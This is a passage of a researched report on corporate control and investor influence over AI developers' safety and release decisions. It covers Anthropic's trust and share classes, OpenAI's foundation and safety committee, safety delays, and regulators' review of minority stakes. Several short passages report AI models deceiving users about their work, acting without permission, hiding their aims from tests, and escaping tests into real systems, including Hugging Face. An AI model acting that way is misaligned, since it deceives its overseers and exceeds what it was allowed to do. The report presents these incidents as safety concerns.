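The trustees make no product decisions, so they have no release decisions for anyone to reverse. The founders and employees would more likely override the trust's power over the board, its choice of directors or the rules that protect it. Neither group can do this without the other's support.

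Class E expires when the founders' Class F share does. The trust would then be free of this override and, in thezvi's reading, would run Anthropic. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also then fall into three groups serving three-year terms, so that shareholders could never replace all of their own directors at one meeting. The trust is therefore weakest while the founders are still in charge, which may well be when the riskiest decisions come up.

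### A delayed release at Anthropic

Suppose that in spring 2027 Amodei delays a new version of Claude for three months because of its test results, and Amazon, which had planned to sell it from April, objects.

Amazon would first complain to Amodei. A parity clause may entitle Amazon's customers to the model on the same day as everyone else's, but that doesn't help while the model is withheld from everyone. Amazon could threaten to hold back money, but its promised installments depend on computing capacity, which the delay doesn't affect. Google's revenue-linked funding gives it more leverage, because Anthropic might miss the targets without the new model.

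Amazon could next appeal to the directors, none of whom it chose. Under Delaware law the board oversees the company's management, so the directors could instruct Amodei to release the model, or could replace him. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that a dangerous release must go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

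The vote would depend on whether the trust had filled its fourth board seat. In early October it had filled three, with Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. At that time Amodei could also break a tie, provided he was a director without a conflict of interest. If both were still true in 2027 and the board's other three seats were full, a motion to release the model would need four of the six directors, because Amodei could break a 3–3 tie to keep his delay in place. If the trust filled its fourth seat, its four directors could outvote him on their own.

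The trustees could step in next. If they thought the delay was a mistake, or if the board ordered a release they considered reckless, they could replace their directors with people who agreed with them. But replacing directors takes longer than a release, which can be done in an afternoon.

The founders could do less here than their 50.1% suggests. They could defeat a shareholder proposal demanding the model, and four of them could vote Amodei off the board at an election, but the trust's directors would keep their seats. Amodei would remain chief executive until the board dismissed him. The employees' Class E votes would matter only if the trustees became the obstacle.

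The remaining way to challenge a safety decision is in court. A public benefit corporation's shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, and in a listed company they need only own $2 million of shares. Amazon holds tens of thousands of times that amount and doesn't need voting shares to sue, but it would almost certainly lose. The law protects informed directors with no personal interest in the matter, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. A person of sound judgment could easily approve a three-month delay backed by test results. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, which makes it harder for them to claim they were surprised.

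The structure would face a harder test if Amodei instead wanted to release the model and the safety staff objected. The directors could stop him, and the trust could replace directors who refused to. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Amazon would welcome the release and would not need to do anything. Members of the public could not sue to enforce Anthropic's purpose, because Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders.

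### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a simpler formal arrangement, in which a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business throughout. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the foundation took a 26% stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation may appoint and remove every director of the company, according to Stokel-Walker. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake but got no such right.

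Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the change, because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under one of the resulting conditions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than anything in Anthropic's published documents, and Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to OpenAI's foundation, not the company, can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

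At OpenAI, who can overrule a safety decision depends on who made it. If Altman delayed a model, the company's board could order him to release it, much as Anthropic's board could order Amodei. If the safety committee halted the release, neither Altman nor the company's board could lift the halt. The foundation's board could try to get around the committee by changing its members, as a parent board usually can, though the attorneys general would be watching.

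Many of the same people sit on both boards, which is the arrangement's weak point. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, although he is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

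The agreement could also change. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. Investors could create that pressure without a vote, by offering less for the shares. The attorneys general could refuse, so two elected officials have some say over whether OpenAI's safety committee keeps its powers. Anthropic has no published equivalent.

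### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could in theory have kept its most capable systems from Microsoft by declaring that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Microsoft's license excluded. The clause was a clumsy safeguard because it did nothing about a dangerous model that fell short of AGI. It also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed a year earlier to tie AGI to a system capable of earning at least $100 billion in profits. Deciding whether a system meets that test depends on financial forecasts, and a model could be dangerous long before it did.

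The October 2025 agreement removed most of the clause's force by extending Microsoft's license to models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was to end when the independent panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If the companies kept this research term when they amended the agreement in April 2026, ending that access is the main effect a declaration of AGI would still have.

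OpenAI's board can no longer withhold a finished model from Microsoft by calling it AGI. The safety committee can still halt an OpenAI release, but the companies' public summaries don't make clear whether a halt would also bind Microsoft if it already had the model under its license. Microsoft would have reasons to comply, including its reputation and its stake in OpenAI. But a license that remains in force after a safety decision may be worth more to an investor than a vote on that decision.

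### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the nonprofit's six directors, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, controlled the whole business. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Even Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

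The other four directors had the formal authority to prevail, but they lost within four days. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The board refused, and late on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

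On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. On Tuesday night the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

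Brockman and the researchers left before Microsoft made any offer, and the lobbying for Altman had also begun by then, so the order of events doesn't quite support the conclusion that Microsoft reversed the decision. Microsoft's offer did make a mass departure believable, because seven hundred people can't easily find work together and few other employers could have given them the chips to carry on. Microsoft also had a broad license to the technology they had been building.

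The employees had their own motives. Many were loyal to Altman, and many had expected to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive and the other financial investors had no votes either, so their leverage came from that sale. Some of these investors considered suing the board, according to Reuters.

The employees' threat was probably decisive. The directors could have managed for a while without Thrive's deal, and perhaps without new money from Microsoft, but they could not have run OpenAI with about 70 people. Without Microsoft's offer, some of the 700 might have hesitated, but other companies were also trying to hire them, so the revolt might have succeeded anyway. Microsoft's influence is easier to see in what followed. Its executives gave their views on who should join the new board, and it gained an observer seat.

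An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors explained their decision so poorly that employees had little reason to side with them. A board that withheld a dangerous model and published the test results might keep far more of its staff. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the company's governing documents, but almost no employees accepted it.

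A founder and the staff together defeated OpenAI's board without any formal power. At Anthropic, the founders and the staff have a formal route for overruling the trust. This could make a crisis more orderly, since employees would have an option besides threatening to quit. But it also means that the same kind of alliance could defeat the trust while following the rules.

### Do these structures protect safety?

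Anthropic argues that its structure shields difficult decisions from investors, and its share classes support this. Amazon and Google can't elect a director, outvote the founders or take advantage of a deadlock among them, so no strategic investor can stop a cautious chief executive from delaying a product. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has already restricted or delayed products for safety reasons.

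But the same rules would protect a chief executive who didn't want to wait. Nothing in the structure makes Amodei or his co-founders cautious. thezvi complains that the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and that the company won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. He also describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. OpenAI's documents are stronger in one respect, because they name a committee that can halt a release. Two of the people who can monitor OpenAI's business from the foundation, Kolter and Christiano, are also AI safety specialists.

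Another view is that founders are using safety to justify keeping control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven drafts, gives it some support. The first draft contained no founder share and left control with the trust. Anthropic later added the 50.1%, with no end date. The company has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

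Founders also control companies outside AI. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Most companies with such shares let the founders choose the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders can fill three of seven seats. They are protected from public shareholders, but not from the trust until they win over enough employees. OpenAI has disclosed no special voting share for Altman. His position depends on the loyalty of his staff and investors, which protected him in 2023 better than a share class would have, because the directors could not outvote it.

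Skeptics of both companies argue that the votes don't matter, because a developer that needs its investors' money and computing will not delay a release they want. No published clause lets a supplier order a release. The pressure comes from bills that fall due before a model is released, and its strength depends on how large those bills are relative to the developer's cash.

Anthropic currently faces little financial pressure to avoid a safety delay. If a three-month delay cut its revenue by a fifth, it would lose about $3.4 billion at its third-quarter 2026 pace, less than 3% of the cash and short-term investments it held even before its listing. Its directors could approve such a delay without raising money. The pressure would grow if sales fell for longer, because Anthropic's large commitments to its cloud providers would not fall with them.

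OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest authority at either company to stop a release, but OpenAI can less afford a delay, because its revenue had stalled by late 2026 and part of its promised funding is conditional. Stopping a release would also lower the value of the foundation's own 26% stake, along with everyone else's.

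## Effects on safety testing and release decisions

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't order a developer to release a model, but their contracts can make waiting expensive. Microsoft reportedly once gave users access to an OpenAI model without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. The same investors also supply the computers that safety researchers use, and some check their own software for weaknesses before a dangerous model goes on general sale. Few cases of pressure or help are documented, and nearly all involve OpenAI or Anthropic.

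### What a delay costs

Anthropic earns most of its money from usage but pays for most of its computing on fixed terms. It told investors that growing more slowly than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The payments due in the year to September 2027 average about $5.9 billion a month. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $5.6 billion a month, so Anthropic has to grow just to cover these payments from revenue.

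Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's sales in one recent quarter. A six-month delay would cost less than 80% of sales, because many customers would keep using the older model. The bigger danger is that customers would leave. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long contract.

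Fixed bills put more pressure on a developer's release dates than on its training dates. A developer that withholds a finished model has already paid for the training and gives up sales immediately. If it postpones training instead, it can keep selling its existing models and use the rented chips for something else. Anthropic had to buy extra capacity at high prices in 2026, so it could have used any chips freed by a training delay to serve paying customers.

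Deadlines can also come from a developer's own managers. In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to hurry tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A spokesman conceded that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Neither article attributes the pressure to an investor.

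### Pressure from rivals

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi attributes this partly to a period of lower quality in its models just as OpenAI's Astra impressed people. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Reuters described as an answer to Astra.

Anthropic said there was no contradiction, because the essay concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. That position is coherent, and it left the company free to release the model it needed.

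Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a regular rating of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do.

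Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab backed away from their pledges even though they are parts of large companies and no cloud provider holds a minority stake in them. Competition alone therefore seems to be enough to cause a retreat. Corporate investment may make it worse by keeping more developers competing, but there is no way to tell from the pledges themselves.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the joint safety board

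The best-documented clash between an investor's product and a safety review involves Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product, and the review included a search for abilities nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

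In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

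Microsoft's 2023 statement and the New Yorker's report can both be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India and before the public launch in March 2023. But a test on real users looks much like a first release, which the procedure was meant to cover.

If the report is right, the board failed because Microsoft already had the model and could run it on its own servers without OpenAI's involvement. Microsoft was then preparing to relaunch Bing with OpenAI's technology, but the published accounts don't establish that a launch date drove the decision. The case is also from 2022, when a model's mistakes in a search engine could do much less damage than a current model's could.

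### What Anthropic told investors, and what it then did

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect model weights from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also said its safety work might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports.

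The reported text contains no promise to accept a large disadvantage. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote an earlier draft in which Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi interprets the company's position to be that it would not slow down alone, but would let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what others did.

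Fast releases leave less time for tests, and the tests are getting harder to trust. Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Models sometimes recognize that they are in a test and change their behavior. They are also getting better at concealing their aims, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure how well models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Tests can also go wrong through human error. An outside testing partner mistakenly left four of Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and they got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

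Anthropic voluntarily slowed down on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). More than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, moved to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and pointed out that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

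Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

Anthropic will experiment on its own with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. Amodei wants the industry to start with 60 to 90 days. Some of the difference may come from the time regulators would need, but Anthropic presumably also chose a shorter wait because it is worried about its rivals.

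Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock market listing could cloud decisions such as delaying a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Employees' financial stakes may matter most here. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, so a 10% fall in the price would reduce the average holding by over $4 million on paper. Holdings differ hugely between early and recent recruits, and many employees have pledged shares to charity.

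The November delay did no visible damage to Anthropic's share price, which was about a quarter higher in early December, after the announcement, than at the close of the second day of trading. Prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is a short time, but shareholders who thought the delay was a disaster would have sold. There is no public sign that Amazon or Google objected.

### Delays that investors did not prevent

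OpenAI and Anthropic have together announced at least seven delays for safety or security reasons since mid-2025, while large companies held stakes in both.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | A model whose weights anyone could download | Open-ended when announced | More safety tests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Open-ended when announced | Its skill at hacking |
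| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Weeks | US government concerns about hacking |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Weeks | Potentially critical hacking ability |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release dropped | Deception and exceeding its permissions |
| Disclosed October 2026 | Anthropic | Training of a new base model | More than a month | Theft of weights |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

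OpenAI's decision on September 28 to pull the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product as soon as October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two kinds of test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* describes it as more capable than earlier models at finishing demanding jobs without help, so OpenAI gave up a better product. Jain said it is difficult to keep a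 model within its limits without making it give up too easily when it meets obstacles.

OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often shown new models, but it had already released three GPT-6 models that month, so its customers had something new to buy. The company was also under close scrutiny because two of its models had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

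The other cases vary in strength as evidence. OpenAI gave up little direct revenue by postponing its free downloadable model, but Sam Altman also had a good reason to wait. He pointed out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 after the US government raised concerns, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), so that delay is weak evidence of what the company would do unprompted.

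In August, OpenAI and Anthropic took the opposite positions from what their reputations might suggest. OpenAI paused some work on models because of Astra's hacking ability, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The list is also biased, because developers announce the releases they postpone but have no reason to announce the ones they should have postponed. A delay is good publicity for a company about to go public, as both then were. Most of these delays lasted only weeks, so a developer with a lead of a few months could wait that long and still be ahead. The delays show that developers with corporate investors can still postpone releases, but not whether they would have waited longer without the bills.

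### Money, computers and controls

Safety researchers need computing power, and investors provided most of the money that first paid for it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing it used for research went to safety work. In the first half of that year, it spent roughly $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers. If the 6% applied to all of that, safety work received about $390 million of computing in six months. 정 puts Anthropic's revenue for 2024 at $386 million. A company funded only by its own sales could not have paid for safety research on this scale so soon.

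The estimate is generous, because it is based on one week and assumes that the 6% also covers large training runs. No published agreement sets money aside for safety research, so the 6% is Anthropic's own choice. The same investors paid for most of the other 94%, which Anthropic spent making the models that need the safety work. Anthropic told investors that safety research is "resource-intensive", competes with chips and salaries for limited funds, and brings uncertain returns.

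Cloud providers also help protect models from theft. Anthropic rents most of its machines, so its suppliers control the buildings and much of the hardware that stores its model weights. Anthropic is responsible for securing its own software and staff. By the end of November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a number Amodei called representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. It has also set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

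A cloud provider that sells Claude can check who its customers are, notice a stolen account and cut off someone who is breaking the rules. But selling through a provider also splits the work of catching misuse between the provider and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that customer verification varies by access route, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three big clouds, so any weakness there would matter a good deal. It is unclear from published reports which route has the weakest checks. A provider would offer these controls to any large developer, whether or not it owned shares in that developer.

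### Project Glasswing: do stakes buy early access?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It didn't release the model to the public but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in widely used open-source software before attackers got similar tools. By then, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

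Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations got access at the start. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. According to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June, bringing the total to around 200. The new organizations had to meet its security requirements first.

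At least four of the eleven (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so before the launch. Broadcom bought shares at the November listing. The others may hold small, undisclosed stakes.

Any sensible plan to secure the world's software would have included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia whether or not they had invested, which can explain the high proportion of investors on the launch list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, Google and Microsoft also make leading browsers and operating systems, and Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on. Apple, which makes operating systems used by more than a billion people, is also on the list without being known as an investor, as is the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The financial funds that put billions into Anthropic aren't on the list, but they don't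 write operating systems, so their absence isn't evidence for or against a link between investment and inclusion.

A better test would compare similar organizations that differ mainly in whether they own shares. Asian mobile operators come close. SK Telecom, a shareholder since 2023, is the only one in Glasswing, according to 정. NTT Docomo and Singtel also have large networks to defend. But SK Telecom had worked with Anthropic for three years and suffered a huge data theft in 2025, so its contacts and obvious need could also explain its inclusion.

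Samsung's case may also suggest a link between investment and access. Its venture arm joined Anthropic's funding round in the second quarter of 2026, and the company reportedly entered Glasswing in June. NATO, which has no stake in Anthropic, reportedly entered at the same time. Determining whether investment affected invitations would require the names of all 200 or so participants and all of Anthropic's shareholders, and neither list seems to be public. From what is known, a stake was neither necessary for an invitation nor the most likely reason for one, though the working relationship that comes with a stake may have helped a few borderline candidates.

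Restricted access also gives an investor less reason to object to a delayed release. Amazon loses sales while a model stays off the general market, but its engineers can use the model to repair Amazon's own systems. Companies outside the program, however, have to wait for their defenses to improve.

### Safety terms in investment agreements

An investor could include safety terms in the deal. It might pay an installment only after independent experts had tested the latest model, or let the developer miss a revenue target without penalty if test results had led it to delay a release. The second term would probably do more good, because the developer would lose less by waiting.

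Neither kind of term appears in what has become public. The conditions that reporters have found in Amazon's and Google's funding for Anthropic concern computing capacity and revenue. The FTC's staff did not report any requirement that a developer pass a safety test to receive money, but they redacted a subject on which one investor had a say, which could be safety.

Microsoft's deals with OpenAI come closest to including safety terms. The joint board had thresholds and a review, but apparently could not stop Microsoft. The October 2025 agreement added only undefined "guardrails" on Microsoft's use of the most advanced models.

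Published investment policies are no more demanding. The one from NTT Docomo's venture arm centers on a startup's fit with the NTT group. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia don't appear to have published any safety tests or safeguards that they require before investing in a developer. They may still ask about these in private, because a company about to sell a model under its own brand has good reason to. Outsiders can't tell whether an unsatisfactory answer has ever stopped a deal.

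Safety conditions that let an investor withhold money over a safety failure would also give it a new way to influence a developer whose models compete with its own. An independent tester would have to decide whether the developer had met the conditions. Otherwise, the investor could use them as an excuse to withhold money.

### Safety ratings and ownership

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available comparison of developers' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey up to June 3. The table shows each developer's results and ownership. The scores, which run from 0 to 4, come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

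| Rank | Developer | Result | Ownership at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Minority stakes held by Amazon, Google and others |
| 2 | OpenAI | C (2.28) | Minority stakes held by Microsoft, SoftBank and others; controlled by a nonprofit |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Wholly owned by Alphabet |
| 4 | Meta | Above F | Part of a listed company |
| 5–6 | Z.ai | Above F | Chinese developer with corporate investors, including Alibaba |
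| 5–6 | Alibaba Cloud | Above F | Part of a listed company |
| 7 | xAI | F (0.65) | Owned by SpaceX |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Grew out of a hedge fund |
| 9 | Mistral | F | Minority stake held by ASML, about 11%, and others |

The two developers with the biggest cloud companies as minority shareholders came first and second. This is weak evidence that ownership affects safety, because the grouping favors the result. If the ranking were random, two companies picked in advance would take the top two places about 3% of the time. But a group of all developers with minority corporate shareholders would also include Z.ai and Mistral, whose places lower the group's average. Four companies picked in advance would do at least as well as these four did roughly one time in three by chance.

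Both calculations also ignore every difference between the companies except who owns them. The companies also differ in country, size, age, business and whether they let people download their models. Mistral, the lowest-ranked, has not published a full safety framework, which lowers its score whatever its models are like. Large companies can afford staff to write such documents and answer surveys. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

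Safety practices may also attract corporate investment rather than result from it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, about two years before Amazon and Google agreed to invest. A developer with a cautious reputation may appeal to a cloud provider that sells to banks and hospitals.

Comparing each developer before and after it took corporate money would deal with some of this. The index can't provide that comparison, because its first edition came out in November 2024, when Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI for five years and Amazon and Google were already large investors in Anthropic. The closest case is xAI, which SpaceX took over between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. It fell from fourth place to seventh. But Elon Musk ran both companies before and after the takeover, so the takeover changed less than it seems. Over the same months,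 Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without changing owners.

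## What regulators can do about minority stakes

No competition authority is known to have blocked a large cloud provider's investment in OpenAI or Anthropic, or to have attached conditions to one. British, EU and German authorities looked at some of these deals, concluded that merger law did not apply, and did not decide whether the deals harm competition.

### Why non-voting stakes escape review

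Merger law developed to deal with takeovers, so most of its tests look for a buyer that gains votes or control.

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before buying voting shares worth more than roughly $130 million. Non-voting shares don't count, and neither does a convertible note until its holder turns it into voting shares. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids any share purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even one that needed no notification, but it exempts shares that the buyer holds solely as an investment.

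The European Commission reviews a deal if the companies' turnover is large enough and the deal brings a lasting change of control, meaning a change in who can exercise decisive influence over a company.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also review deals that give an investor "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without dictating it. The target must have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together have a large enough share of a UK market. Once a deal is complete and its main facts are known, the CMA has four months to send it for a full investigation.

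Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic was in notes convertible into non-voting shares, so it did not require US premerger notification and fell far short of the "decisive influence" that EU merger rules require. Only the UK's "material influence" test could plausibly have covered it. The companies may have chosen this structure with those rules in mind, but Anthropic had another reason to withhold votes, since giving them to Amazon would have weakened its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

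### Three British decisions

| Partnership | Decided | Material influence? | What stopped the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | Not decided | Too little UK business |
| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | No | No influence found |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Too late to review the 2019 stake, and no control since |

The CMA decided the Amazon case on size alone. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies' combined share was below 25% however the market was defined. The CMA said that Amazon's computing contract, its distribution deal and its right to advise Anthropic's managers could in principle add up to influence, but it did not decide whether they did.

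That obstacle has probably gone. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, which is still less than 3% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue for that year. A new test also covers a buyer with a third of a UK market and £350 million of UK turnover, as long as the target has some link to Britain. Amazon, one of the two largest cloud providers in the country, may well meet it.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, because Google had no votes or board seats and Anthropic used several suppliers, sales channels and investors. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters.

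Google and Anthropic first set out Google's rights in a side letter in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn of them until April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

Google has since become a much bigger backer of Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $10 billion, plus $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). A new review would probably still find that Google has no material influence over Anthropic, because Google's shares carry no general voting rights and Anthropic now has more suppliers and far more cash than in 2024.

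### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain then, and by the time of the decision the time limit had passed. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its next investment, of $10 billion. The CMA again declined to act, reasoning that Microsoft already had this influence and its extent had not changed.

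The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 because Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI. The regulator could intervene only if Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it, which the law firm Macfarlanes explains would create a new merger.

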